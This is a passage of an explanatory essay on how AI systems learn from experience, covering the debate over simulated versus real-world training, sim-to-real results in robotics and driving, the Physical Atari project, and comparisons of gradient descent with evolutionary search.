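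Their example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white squares. At every step, each square's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns on the grid can carry out any computation that a computer can, so a large enough patch of squares could run a learning program. This patch would be the agent. Signals would reach it through the squares at its edge, change its internal state and cause it to send signals out.

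The grid is always larger than the patch. The agent has finitely many squares, so its memory is finite and there will always be some behaviours it can't produce. Predicting the grid also gets harder the further ahead the agent looks. To predict one square's colour one step ahead, it needs to know the colours of 9 squares. For two steps it needs 25, and for a hundred steps it needs 40,401.

### What the theorem says about learning for ever

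Lewandowski and colleagues then needed a way to measure how well an agent keeps adapting. They proposed a quantity called interactivity, which builds on the standard idea that the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Interactivity is

the complexity of the agent's future behaviour − the complexity of that behaviour given its past.

Behaviour includes both what the agent receives and what it does. An agent that only prints zeros in an unchanging world scores close to zero, because its future is simple to begin with. An agent that prints the results of 1,000 coin tosses also scores close to zero. Its future takes about 1,000 bits to describe, but knowing its past doesn't shorten the description. An agent scores highly only if its behaviour is complicated but predictable from its past. The paper proves that the highest score an agent can reach depends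 on its capacity.

An agent can score well on this measure without learning anything new. If it stores a random sequence of 1,000 bits and repeats it forever, the next 1,000 bits it outputs are complicated to describe from scratch but easy to predict from its past.

No program can calculate this kind of complexity in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues used the agent's own prediction errors as a substitute. They measured interactivity as the total squared error the agent would make over the next few steps if its predictor stopped learning now, minus the total if the predictor kept learning. If those totals are 18 and 8, the agent's interactivity is 10. If the agent does stop learning, the two totals are the same, so its interactivity is zero.

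The paper's main theorem, which concerns this second measure, is that an agent trying to maximise its interactivity is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the agent's score is the amount by which further learning reduces its errors. The theorem doesn't show that every agent needs to keep learning. A chess program built only to win can stop training once it is strong enough and continue to play just as well.

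The experiment also ran entirely in software. The agent had no outside environment and observed only its own actions. It had to keep behaving in ways that its predictor could learn but had not yet learned. Agents that used a common type of neural network failed to keep doing this. Agents with simpler linear networks succeeded by producing wave-like patterns of actions that kept changing, and deeper networks scored higher.

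None of this shows that learning has to take place in the physical world. The environment in the theory is itself a kind of computer, and an artificial world could be larger and more complex than an agent inside it. But a simulator in a data centre is a finite part of the real world, so by the same reasoning it can't contain a complete copy of the world around it. This supports Sutton's doubts about simulation, although a learner may not need a complete copy.

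### Who should build the simulator?

In their 2025 essay on the era of experience, Silver and Sutton argued that AI should learn mainly from its own experience. By 2026 each had founded a company on this idea, but they disagreed about how much of that experience people could create for a machine.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, the Sequoia partners who interviewed Sutton and Javed, also invested in Ineffable. Their announcement of the deal, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describes a "superlearner" that would acquire all its knowledge from its own experience, without pretraining, starting with elementary motor skills.

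Ineffable plans to get that experience from simulation first. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, summarises interviews in which Silver and his co-founder Lasse Espeholt described simulated worlds they call "crucibles". These would be as large as the worlds of massive online games, with simulated physics and millions of interacting agents. Silver and Espeholt hope that simple goals will lead the agents to develop trade, communication and tools. Ineffable considers simulation the fastest and safest route, and plans to hold back from the real world until its agents have proved capable and safe enough. By autumn 2026 it had not published any results, so outsiders could not judge how well this works.

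Another investor, EQT Ventures, defends the plan by pointing to evolution. Its *on a mission to make first contact with superintelligence* notes that evolution had no existing intelligence to copy, only "agents acting in the world, with survival as the feedback". This is the usual argument for learning from the real world, but EQT Ventures uses it to support a company that starts with simulated worlds. The comparison leaves out the important difference that nobody had to design the world in which animals evolved.

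Sutton told Sequoia that training on synthetic data was a "big mistake", because the world is infinitely complex and "any simulation of it is microscopic". He gave the example of friction and wear in a robot's motors. He also said that he cared about what was going on in his interviewers' minds, and that he could not learn this from any synthetic data.

Javed asked how people would train a drone to find its way by echoes, as a bat does. They would need experts who already understood the task to decide what data to generate. A drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts. Huang pointed out that people can create unlimited artificial worlds, but Javed replied that data from 50 different universes wouldn't help unless someone had already worked out what the task requires.

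Huang's better counterexample was self-driving cars. She said that many of the newest companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation and then adapted them to real roads, and that this had worked very well. Javed answered that large teams of engineers must have built those simulators, found where they differed from real roads and fixed them, probably several times. The engineers were therefore learning from the real world on the cars' behalf, and he wanted the agent to do this work itself.

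Javed and Sutton do not reject simulation. Javed said agents should learn from "simulators they make themselves". An agent that has learned a model from its own experience can correct the model when a prediction fails, but someone has to notice and fix the mistakes in a simulator built by people.

Sutton accepted that AlphaGo and systems that use Lean can plan well, but said this was because people already knew the rules and could give them to the machine. He also claimed that no AI program had learned a model and then planned with it, though he admitted this might sound strange. At least one program clearly had: DeepMind's MuZero, which Silver helped to create, learned its own model of Go, chess, shogi and Atari games in 2019 and used it to plan. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to models with abstractions that the program had discovered for itself. For example, a person planning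 a trip thinks about catching a flight to another city without imagining every second of the journey, whereas Dreamer 4 predicts its world one image at a time.

Dreamer 4 also falls between the two positions. Its designers didn't have to program the rules of Minecraft, but the agent learned them from experience it hadn't gathered itself. Sutton and Javed want a system that keeps checking its model against the real world and correcting the model. Dreamer 4 shows that practice inside a learned model can work, but not that a system can keep such a model accurate over years of use.

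### The flat Earth test

Silver has also argued against relying on human data with a thought experiment in which a model learns only from people who think the Earth is flat, and so never finds out that they are wrong. But the same problem can affect a simulator. If these people built one, they would probably make its world flat, and an agent exploring it would find plenty of evidence for their belief.

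The history of measuring the Earth shows how this could happen. In the third century BC, Eratosthenes compared the midsummer sun at noon in two Egyptian cities about 5,000 stadia (an ancient unit of length) apart. The sun was directly overhead in Syene but about 7.2 degrees from overhead in Alexandria. If the Earth is round and the sun very far away, the Earth's circumference must be 250,000 stadia. But the two measurements also fit a flat Earth with a small sun about 40,000 stadia above Syene.

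A third measurement, 20,000 stadia from Syene, could show which explanation is right. The sun there should be 28.8 degrees from overhead if the Earth is round, but 26.8 degrees if it is flat. An agent in the flat simulator would always get 26.8, however often it measured the angle, so someone has to take the measurement on the real Earth.

However, a simulator's results don't always match its builders' beliefs. Suppose the builders think the Earth is flat but know the law of gravity. If they simulate a huge cloud of rock under that law, instead of putting in a ready-made planet, the rock will collapse into a ball. Similarly, AlphaZero's creators knew the rules of chess but not all the best ways to play, and they learned some of these from their program. A simulator can reveal unexpected consequences of what its builders know, but it can't supply facts they don't know or correct a mistake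 in the laws they give it.

Even a world with the wrong facts may teach useful skills. An agent in the flat world could learn to measure angles, compare explanations and choose a test that tells them apart. It could then repeat the test on the real Earth. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues' program learned how to experiment from recordings of an expert, then discovered new causes on its own.

Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* describes related evidence from researchers at Tel Aviv University and Stanford. One model wrote short computer programs that produced sequences of symbols, and a second learned to predict those sequences. The researchers rewarded the first model according to how much its sequences helped the second learn. All the training data came from the two models, yet with more training the second became better at predicting real text, images,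 sounds, music, computer code and DNA. It also learned faster when later given real data. The researchers stressed that the models were small and that this kind of training can't teach facts about the real world.

The second model learned only to predict, so the study gives little evidence about how well an agent's skills would carry over. But it makes Silver's plan more plausible. Agents might learn in simulation how to investigate a world, even if they have to learn the facts about ours elsewhere.

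### Rules, laws and unknown facts

How far artificial worlds can take a machine depends on what it is learning and on how much people already know about it.

In Go and formal mathematics, the rules define the whole subject. A game of Go played in a computer is a real game of Go, and a proof that Lean correctly accepts is valid everywhere. Silver's approach is right for these subjects, as AlphaZero and AlphaProof have shown. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, far more than any computer could store, so even AlphaZero has to rely on approximations. But an agent can find more positions by playing more Go, without information from outside the game. Sutton and Javed's own explanation, that AlphaGo worked because people knew the rules, supports using this approach for Go. People still have a role in mathematics, because Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem is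 interesting.

Driving and walking are different, because people know most of the physical laws involved but computers are too slow to work out everything that follows from them. To simulate water under a tyre, an engineer might divide the space into small cubes and calculate how the water moves between them. If each cube is half as wide, there are eight times as many, and the simulation usually has to take time steps half as long, so the calculation takes about 16 times as much work. With cubes a tenth as wide, it takes about 10,000 times as much. Simulators have to leave out detail to run at a useful speed, and nobody can be sure in advance which details a car or a robot will need.

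For these skills, a machine can do most of its practice in simulation, where it can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, but someone has to compare the simulator with the real world and correct it. Engineers can do this, as they have for self-driving cars. Sutton and Javed's approach would have a clear advantage if there were too many situations for engineers to check, or if conditions kept changing after the machine was in use, as they do when motors wear out.

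Sutton and Javed are right about subjects where the facts are not yet known, which include much of biology and other people's minds. Suppose a company builds a simulator to test a drug that acts on cells in a way nobody has measured. The programmers have to guess the size of the effect. If they guess 20 per cent, an agent can run a million simulated trials and become very confident that the effect is 20 per cent, but it will have learned only what the programmers guessed.

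A machine can learn about the real world without taking its own measurements. AlphaFold learned from scientists' laboratory work, and a language model can learn a good deal about people from what they have written. A developer could use language models to play the customers in a simulated shop. These simulated customers would probably behave much like customers in general, but they could not reveal what a particular person wants today or how people will react to something entirely new.

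Much ordinary work combines all three kinds of problem. A delivery robot has to choose an efficient order for its stops, which is a purely mathematical problem once it has a map and travel times. Its wheels have to grip icy pavement, and the physics of that is well understood but takes a lot of computation to simulate. It also has to find out whether a customer will come to the door, which it can't learn from any simulator.

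EQT Ventures imagines Ineffable building a system that could rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology from its own experience. Agents in a simulated world could rediscover mathematics, which would be the same there. They could rediscover the physics that the builders had put into the simulator, but not any physics that the builders didn't know. They might also invent a language, but there is no reason it should be English or any other human language. To talk to people, the agents would have to learn from people or their writing.

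Simulation can still reduce real-world testing, even when the simulator lacks important facts. For example, a simulator that contains what biologists already know about a disease might help a program choose ten promising drugs from a list of a thousand. Researchers would then have to test those ten on cells and eventually on patients, and wait for the results.

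## Do skills learned in simulation work on physical machines?

Robots can walk and fly using skills learned in simulation, but skills for handling objects transfer less reliably. Robots usually do worse in the real world than in the simulator, and roboticists call this difference the sim-to-real gap. If a robot completes a task in 95 per cent of simulated attempts and 60 per cent of real ones, the gap is 35 percentage points.

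*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes this loss of performance from errors in the simulator. Every simulator has errors, but many don't affect the task. For example, the wrong floor colour doesn't affect how a robot walks if it relies on sensing its joints. A small performance gap also doesn't prove that a robot works well, since one that fails nine times out of ten in both simulation and reality has no gap.

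### What simulators get wrong

Contact between objects is one of the hardest things to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, and their surfaces stick, slip and separate. Simulators often model a contact as a few points or a simple spring so that they can run quickly.

A single wrong number in a simulator can make a learned skill fail on a physical robot. Suppose a robot holds a 1-kilogram bottle, which weighs 9.8 newtons, between two fingers. The friction at each finger can support at most the force of that finger multiplied by the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the surfaces grip. If the coefficient is 0.5 in the simulator, each finger has to press with 9.8 newtons. If the real coefficient is 0.3, each finger has to press with 16.3 newtons, and a robot that learned to press with 9.8 will drop the bottle.

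Simulators also idealise the robot. Most treat its parts as perfectly rigid and its motors as responding at once, although real motors lag and gears have some play. Few model the battery, whose voltage falls when the motors draw a lot of power, so a real robot may be weakest during its most demanding movements. Many add the same random noise everywhere in a depth camera's image, whereas a real camera tends to lose data at the edges of objects. Engineers often leave out wear, heat and lost messages.

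During reinforcement learning, a robot may also come to rely on these errors, as an agent can when it practises inside a learned world model.

### How engineers reduce the gap

The most common remedy is domain randomization, which trains the robot in many altered versions of the simulator. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes two kinds. Visual randomization changes the simulator's appearance, such as its lighting and textures, while dynamics randomization changes physical properties such as mass and friction. Engineers choose a range for each property, and the simulator picks new values from it for each practice run. This makes the robot more likely to learn behaviour that works across the range, which engineers hope includes the real world.

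If the friction in the bottle example varies between 0.3 and 0.7, the robot can learn to press with at least 16.3 newtons every time. That would hold the bottle but might crush a thin plastic one. Some controllers avoid this kind of compromise by inferring the current conditions from what happened after their recent commands, and adjusting to them.

Randomization covers only what engineers thought to vary. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that varying the images can't correct errors in the physics and that engineers still need to test the result on a real machine.

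A second remedy is to fit the simulator to measurements of the real robot. Engineers give the real and simulated robots the same commands, compare how they move, and adjust the simulated masses, friction and delays to make their movements match. If a mismatch remains because the simulator's equations leave something out, they can train another model to predict the remaining error and use its predictions to correct the simulator.

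Finally, the robot can complete its training in the real world. *World Models* (2026) describes a method that uses what a robot learned in simulation to judge which situations are promising during real-world practice. On real object-handling tasks, the robot learned from this practice at least twice as efficiently as with methods that didn't use simulation.

Most projects combine these remedies and repeat them after each test on the real robot.

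### A robot hand and a racing drone

In an early test of the limits of domain randomization, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a robot hand's controller entirely in simulation (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). Their automatic version of the method started with a single simulated environment and widened the range of conditions whenever the controller could handle the current ones.

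OpenAI estimated that the neural network had practised for a total of about 13,000 simulated years. The real hand then solved 60 per cent of the easier scrambles it attempted, but only 20 per cent of the hardest. It could keep working with two fingers tied together, which it had never practised. The network learned how to turn the cube without dropping it, but a standard algorithm decided which faces to turn.

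Four years later, a drone called Swift beat champion pilots after learning mostly in simulation. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) first trained it in simulation by rewarding it for moving towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view, which took less than an hour on one workstation. They then flew the real drone around the track while cameras in the room recorded its actual path. They used a small amount of this data to build two corrections, one for errors in the drone's estimate of its own position and one for errors in the simulated physics. They added both to the simulator and trained the drone further.

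Swift raced three human champions, who each had a week to practise on the track, and won 15 of 25 races. It also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower.

Swift and the human pilots each had advantages in the contest. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots averaged 220, and it could sense its own acceleration. The pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often, and the pilots could continue after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do. Swift could fail if the lighting changed, because its vision system depended on the track looking as it had during training.

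### Walking on two legs

Walking robots now learn almost entirely in simulation. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) says that a stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, or months of continuous operation on a real robot. The running time alone may be shorter, since 50 million actions at 50 a second take less than 12 days. But a robot learning to walk keeps falling over, and people have to pick it up and repair it.

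In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking controllers in simulation in a quarter of an hour on a single graphics card. They simulated thousands of robots at once on flat and rough ground, varied their mass, friction and response delays, and pushed them every few seconds. The resulting controllers worked on two models of physical humanoid robot. With more computing power, the researchers used the same approach to teach one of these models a dance lasting over two minutes.

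In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), a physical humanoid robot trained in simulation crossed stepping stones in all ten attempts with no further tuning. It also succeeded in nine out of ten attempts each on stairs, gaps and narrow beams. The researchers used only one model of robot and had not tried it on rough ground outdoors.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) compared how closely a humanoid robot followed six set motions, such as marching and dancing, in simulation and in reality. The total error in its joint positions was over 40 per cent larger on the real robot, but this was only about 0.7 degrees more per joint, so the robot could still perform the movements.

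A robot that seldom falls may still be unsafe. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who used evolution to argue that sensing and movement were the hard part of intelligence, advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking humanoid. A robot twice as tall, wide and deep as another is eight times as heavy, and its motors put much more energy into keeping it upright. If it falls, its legs can hit someone hard.

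### Why objects are harder than floors

Results for handling objects are more uneven. *Zero-HLM* (2026) tested humanoids that had to walk to a table and move objects. One of Nvidia's general-purpose robot models completed 43.3 per cent of its real attempts after further training on 100 simulated demonstrations, and 46.7 per cent after training on 100 real ones instead. Simulated demonstrations were therefore about as useful as real ones, but both versions failed more often than they succeeded. The comparison also doesn't cover the model's earlier training, and Nvidia trains these models partly on recordings from real robots.

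Robots can perform real tasks much better when they learn from both simulated and real data than from real data alone. *Physical AI* describes an experiment with a robot arm and a humanoid in which adding simulated data to real demonstrations raised the average success rate on six real tasks from 45 to 83 per cent.

We can't compare these percentages directly with those for walking, because the tasks differ in difficulty. But there are reasons to expect walking and flying to transfer better than handling objects. A drone in flight touches only air, and a walking robot usually touches only the ground. A hand may touch an object in many places at once, and the object can slip, bend or roll.

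Walking also tolerates larger errors. People walking on a level floor need a coefficient of friction of only about 0.2, so a floor with a real value of 0.3 instead of the expected 0.5 would still be safe for ordinary steps, although the same error made the robot drop the bottle. A walking robot can also correct a poor step with the next one, whereas a dropped glass may break.

Engineers can measure the robot's own body once and reuse the results, but they can't do this for every object in a kitchen. The robot also usually needs camera images to find those objects, and images are harder to simulate realistically than joint angles or distances.

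Contact causes problems even in walking. In *AGILE* (2026), all five humanoid tasks transferred to real robots, but inaccurate models of motors and contact were among the main causes of earlier failures. The researchers demonstrated the transfer but did not measure how accurately the real robots moved.

### Brooks and the sense of touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argues that better simulation and more video won't be enough to teach robots to use their hands. He starts from earlier successes in machine learning, in which programs learned from huge collections of data to recognise speech and images and to write text. People had already developed ways to record and transmit all three, through telephones, cameras and writing. These methods kept what a person needs to understand the message, but nobody has developed anything similar for touch.

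A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations when an object starts to slip. A person can therefore hold an unfamiliar bottle gently and tighten their grip if it slips, without knowing the friction in advance. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long.

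Brooks was criticising companies such as Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoids mainly on video of people working. He concluded that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who in March 2025 called the remaining difficulties a "few-years-away problem".

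Several readers objected. One pointed out that sceptics had also expected language models to fail because they had no experience of the things words refer to. That reader added that nobody has a dexterity dataset as large as the internet. Another suggested that robots could use other sensors, such as ultrasound, instead of touch. Brooks answered that he was arguing only against learning from ordinary cameras alone, not against such solutions.

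The numbed woman still lit her match, so the experiment shows only that touch makes people faster and more reliable at the task. She had also learned to handle matches with normal fingers, and someone who had never had a sense of touch might use a different technique. OpenAI's hand is a partial counterexample to Brooks, because its controller used the positions of the fingertips and the cube, not measurements of touch. But it had to learn to handle only one object, and it failed on most of the hardest scrambles.

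The 2026 results show that robots can learn some useful handling from simulation and demonstrations. They don't refute Brooks, who asked whether a robot could match people across a wide range of manual work. A stronger test would be whether a robot without touch sensors could take an unseen object out of a bag, or light a match as quickly as a person.

### Driving through generated worlds

Cars are easier than hands in one respect, because they are supposed to avoid touching most things. The main difficulty is predicting other road users. In 2025 researchers at Apple described Gigaflow, a simulator in which cars learned by driving among copies of themselves for 1.6 billion kilometres. One computer with eight graphics processors could simulate 42 years of driving in an hour. The resulting driver outperformed earlier systems in tests based on recordings of real traffic, although it had never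 trained on human driving. In simulation, it went an average of 17.5 years between incidents, but that figure is not evidence of how safely it would drive on a real road.

Developers can also use a learned world model as a driving simulator. In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced one adapted from Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates worlds a user can explore. Waymo's version produces both camera images and data from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Waymo can use it to expose its driving software to scenes its cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

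Genie 3 had learned from a wide range of video, so Waymo didn't need its own recordings of elephants. But a model that can depict an elephant may still be unable to predict how one would react to a braking car. By then Waymo's cars had also driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads without a human driver. Waymo's simulator added rare events to that experience, so we can't tell from its success whether a car could learn to drive safely without real driving.

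### Can a world model replace a simulator?

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, compared world models with ordinary simulators. They reviewed 200 works and listed eight things a simulator should provide:

| Requirement | What it means for a driving simulator | Share of works that focus on it |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | The user can choose the scene and what happens in it | 62.5% |
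| Interaction | The world responds to what the car does | 40% |
| Stability | Buildings don't change during a long drive | 40% |
| Evaluation | There are ways to test whether the results are accurate | 25.5% |
| Diversity | It can produce many different situations | 23% |
| State feedback | A program can read exact positions and speeds | 22.5% |
| Building objects | It can create cars, roads and people | 19% |
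| Physics | Objects obey physical laws | 17% |

The percentages measure how much attention researchers gave each requirement, not how well the models met it. Researchers gave stability a good deal of attention, for example, but Wang and colleagues still consider it a weakness over long periods. They concluded that world models can already replace ordinary simulators for interaction and control in certain situations. But the models can't guarantee that objects obey physical laws, the same action may have different results at different times, and objects sometimes appear or vanish for no reason.

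Most world models produce only images, which makes it harder to calculate rewards accurately. Suppose a simulated car stops near a pedestrian. An ordinary simulator stores both positions, so a program can calculate that the car stopped 40 centimetres away and set the reward accordingly. With a generated video, the program has to estimate the distance from the picture, and may get it wrong. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of the 163 systems they checked let a program look up the state of objects or their physical properties directly.

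World models are therefore most useful where realistic images matter more than exact forces. They can help a car recognise an unusual scene, but they are less suitable for teaching a robot hand how hard to grip, because video shows an object slipping but not the forces that caused it.

### Taking Atari out of the emulator

Even a simple video game becomes harder when a machine plays it on real equipment. AI researchers usually train programs on old Atari games in an emulator, software that imitates the console. The emulator pauses while the program chooses a move, then carries it out at once. John Carmack, the programmer known for *Doom* and *Quake*, objected in his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) that "Reality is not a turn based game".

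Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, pointed a camera at a screen and used motors to move a real joystick. The game now kept running while the program chose its move, so a program that was still deciding when the ball arrived missed it. Each move also took effect only after a delay, by which time the ball was somewhere else.

Most older learning algorithms worked fairly well despite the delay, though their scores fell. Many newer ones, which need much less practice in an emulator, failed badly. They predict the results of each action as if it took effect immediately. Programmers could restore much of the performance by giving the algorithm the exact delay, but Carmack thought this avoided the real problem, which was getting the program to handle the delay on its own. He also reported broken motors and joysticks. To his surprise, the hardest part was getting the computer to read the score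 reliably, which it needed to calculate the reward.

Javed and Sutton worked on the project with him, and *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved version. Its total delay was about 165 milliseconds, similar to a person's reaction time. At 60 images a second, the game advances about ten images before the joystick responds. The system learned all six games the team tried, practising each in runs of about five and a half hours. The runs took about 145 hours altogether, and nobody had to intervene.

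The team then moved the trained programs to a second robot built to the same design, where the programs did worse on all six games. In *Pong*, the program moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. The researchers let the programs for two of the games keep learning on the new robot, and their performance improved.

Javed and colleagues pointed out that if two nearly identical robots differ enough to matter, a simulator could differ even more from a real robot. This supports their view that machines should keep learning after training. But the programs had practised on only one robot, with no randomization to prepare them for another. The team left testing simulation-trained programs on the same equipment to future work, so the experiment can't show which approach is better.

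### How much work people still do

A short training time in simulation may exclude months of engineering. Simulation saves time only if building and correcting the simulator takes less time than training on the real machine would have.

| Project | What the machine learned | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hand | To turn the cube without dropping it | A specially adapted robot, an algorithm for choosing moves and, for the best results, a cube with sensors inside |
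| Swift | To fly the track at racing speed | A map of the gates, a separate program to detect them and precise recordings of real flights |
| 15-minute walking | To balance and follow commands | The rewards, the choice of what to randomise and corrections to the simulator |
| Physical Atari (no simulator) | To play by watching the screen | Preset joystick positions, a display that showed the reward in a form the computer could read, and protection for the motors |

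The 15 minutes that Seo and colleagues report is only computing time. They write that engineers normally run the controller on a real robot to find errors, correct the simulator, and repeat the whole training until the robot is reliable. Faster training shortens each round, but a person still has to work out what went wrong. The team simplified some of this work by using fewer than ten reward terms, with nearly the same set for both robots. Reward systems for humanoids often combine more than 20.

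Training on real equipment takes engineering too. Before Physical Atari could run for weeks, its builders had to replace plastic gears with metal ones, keep screws from loosening and smooth the movements that were wearing out the joystick. They also wrote a safety routine that relaxed a motor if it drew too much current.

How much time simulation saves depends on how often engineers can reuse the work of building it. They can use a good simulator of a humanoid's legs to train every robot of that model, and much of it will also work for the next model. Swift's corrections were specific to one drone and one track, so a new track would need new recordings. Simulation is harder for a household robot, because the simulator would have to cover thousands of objects that differ in shape, weight and friction. If engineers have to measure each object, they may save little time compared with letting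 the robot learn by picking it up.

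## How much faster than evolution are other ways of building intelligence?

A machine's progress also depends on how much it learns from each attempt, wherever it gets its experience. Gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every parameter, whereas an animal's early death doesn't show which of its genes to change. The time this saves depends on the task, but we can calculate the difference exactly in a simple case.

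### Searching with and without a gradient

Suppose a model has n parameters, each with one best value, and its error is the sum of the squared distances from those values:

error = d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ².

With two parameters, a graph of the error looks like a round bowl. The gradient gives the slope for each parameter, which here is twice its distance from the best value. Gradient descent can therefore bring every parameter to its best value in one step by subtracting half the parameter's slope from it.

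A random search has to choose a direction without knowing where the bottom is. Even if it then moves exactly the best distance in that direction, it removes only 1/n of the error on average. There are n perpendicular directions, which together account for the whole error, and a random direction is no better on average than any other. After k tries, the share of the error that remains averages

(1 − 1/n)^k.

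Removing 99 per cent of the error takes about 4,600 tries with 1,000 parameters, and 4.6 billion with a billion.

Real models don't have such simple errors, and gradient descent needs many steps too, but the ratio between the methods can stay about the same. One kind of random search makes a small random change, measures how much the error rises or falls, and moves accordingly. *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2015) proves that, ignoring constant factors, this method usually needs at most n times as many steps as gradient descent when the error has a single valley, even a long, narrow one. In a test in Nesterov's 2011 version of the paper, gradient descent took 7,654 steps to reach a certain accuracy, and the random search took about 31,000 times n. Nesterov thought the extra factor of four probably came from a cautious choice of step size.

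Computing the gradient also takes surprisingly little computation. Measuring each slope separately would require running a billion-parameter model a billion and one times. Backpropagation, the standard method for neural networks, works backwards through the calculation and reuses its intermediate results. According to Nesterov, finding all the slopes together takes at most about four times as much computation as calculating the error once. Each step of his random search calculates the error twice, so gradient descent needs less computation overall by a factor of roughly n/2. An evolutionary algorithm that just discards the worse variants gets even less information from each trial than his method, which also uses the failures.

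Random search is at less of a disadvantage when few parameters matter. If only ten out of a billion affect the error, removing 99 per cent of the error takes about 44 tries. The same is true if the error depends on only ten combinations of parameters. A large population can test many directions at once, which saves calendar time but not computation.

Sometimes nobody can calculate an exact gradient. If the result depends on whether a customer buys a product, for example, a program can't work backwards through the customer's brain. Reinforcement learning then has to estimate the gradient from the results of its attempts, and this estimate may be poor. Gradient descent has its largest advantage in tasks like pretraining, where a program can trace how every parameter affected the error.

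### What can evolve in a reasonable time?

The bowl example compares how quickly the methods find something that both can find, but selection may be unable to find some things at all. In *Evolvability* (2009), Leslie Valiant proposed a way to tell which. He imagined an organism that faces n yes-or-no conditions, such as whether each of n proteins is present, and has to respond yes or no to every combination. An ideal rule gives the best response to each combination. The organism gains a point when it follows this rule and loses one when it doesn't, so one that follows it 80 per cent of the time has an average score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

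In each generation, the organism produces a limited number of mutants, each with a limited number of experiences. If some mutants score noticeably better than their parent, selection picks one of them. If none do, it picks one that scores about the same. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process almost always gets close to the ideal rule, from any starting point, without needing too many generations, mutants or experiences. These numbers may grow as a fixed power of n, such as n², but not exponentially, like 2ⁿ. With 100 conditions, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

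For example, an animal might do best to flee only when a shadow is both large and moving. Mutations can add a condition to the animal's current rule, drop one or swap one for another. With n conditions to choose from, there are about n² possible mutants. Valiant proved that rules of this kind are evolvable if every combination of conditions is equally common.

Selection in this model responds only to a mutant's total score, not to what happened on any particular occasion. In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that evolvability is therefore equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries, a known kind of machine learning. The learner proposes a rule and finds out roughly how well its answers match the right ones, but never sees individual examples.

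Reyzin (2020) outlines the proof in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*. Half of it is easy, because measuring a mutant's performance is one of these queries. For the other half, Feldman showed that a learner can learn using only yes-or-no questions about whether a rule's score exceeds a threshold. He then designed an evolutionary algorithm that gets the answers to those questions through selection among mutants.

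The equivalence also holds if the ideal rule gradually changes, according to *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010). Sex can reduce the number of generations needed, because a population can in effect make many queries at once and combine the answers. But it doesn't make new classes of rules evolvable. Feldman and Valiant warned against looking for "some mystical extra power in evolution" just because its results are spectacular.

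### The hidden switches

Imagine a panel of 40 switches, some of which control a lamp. The lamp is on whenever an odd number of those switches are up, and the others do nothing. A learner sees random settings of the switches, and whether the lamp is on for each setting, and has to find out which switches control the lamp. Computer scientists call this problem parity.

Any wrong guess about the set of working switches predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time. For example, if a guess is right except that it includes one dud, its prediction is wrong whenever the dud is up, which is half the time. A mutant that is nearly right therefore scores no better than any other wrong one, and selection can do little better than try the 2⁴⁰ possible sets, about a trillion, at random. Valiant showed that either the number of generations or the population would have to grow exponentially with the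 number of switches.

Linear algebra solves the same problem easily. Take a panel with three switches:

- The lamp is off when only switch 2 is up, so switch 2 is a dud.
- It is on when 1 and 2 are up, so switch 1 works.
- It is on when 2 and 3 are up, so switch 3 works.

Each example is an equation, and with n switches it takes about n examples to find the answer. For the 40-switch panel, 50 random examples are enough more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly. But the examples have to be correct, and according to Reyzin, most experts believe that no efficient method exists in general if some of them are wrong at random.

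A learner that could flip the switches itself wouldn't need algebra. It could flip each switch once and see whether the lamp changed, or flip each one several times if it sometimes misread the lamp. Parity is therefore easy to learn by experiment, though it is hard for selection, which acts only on total scores, and for a learner that can only observe and has unreliable records.

Valiant's result limits what selection can build directly into an animal, but not what the animal can then learn. Evolution produced people, for example, who can learn algebra. Nobody has shown that intelligence depends on solving problems like parity, so the result doesn't limit how intelligent evolved animals can be.

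### Gradient descent has limits too

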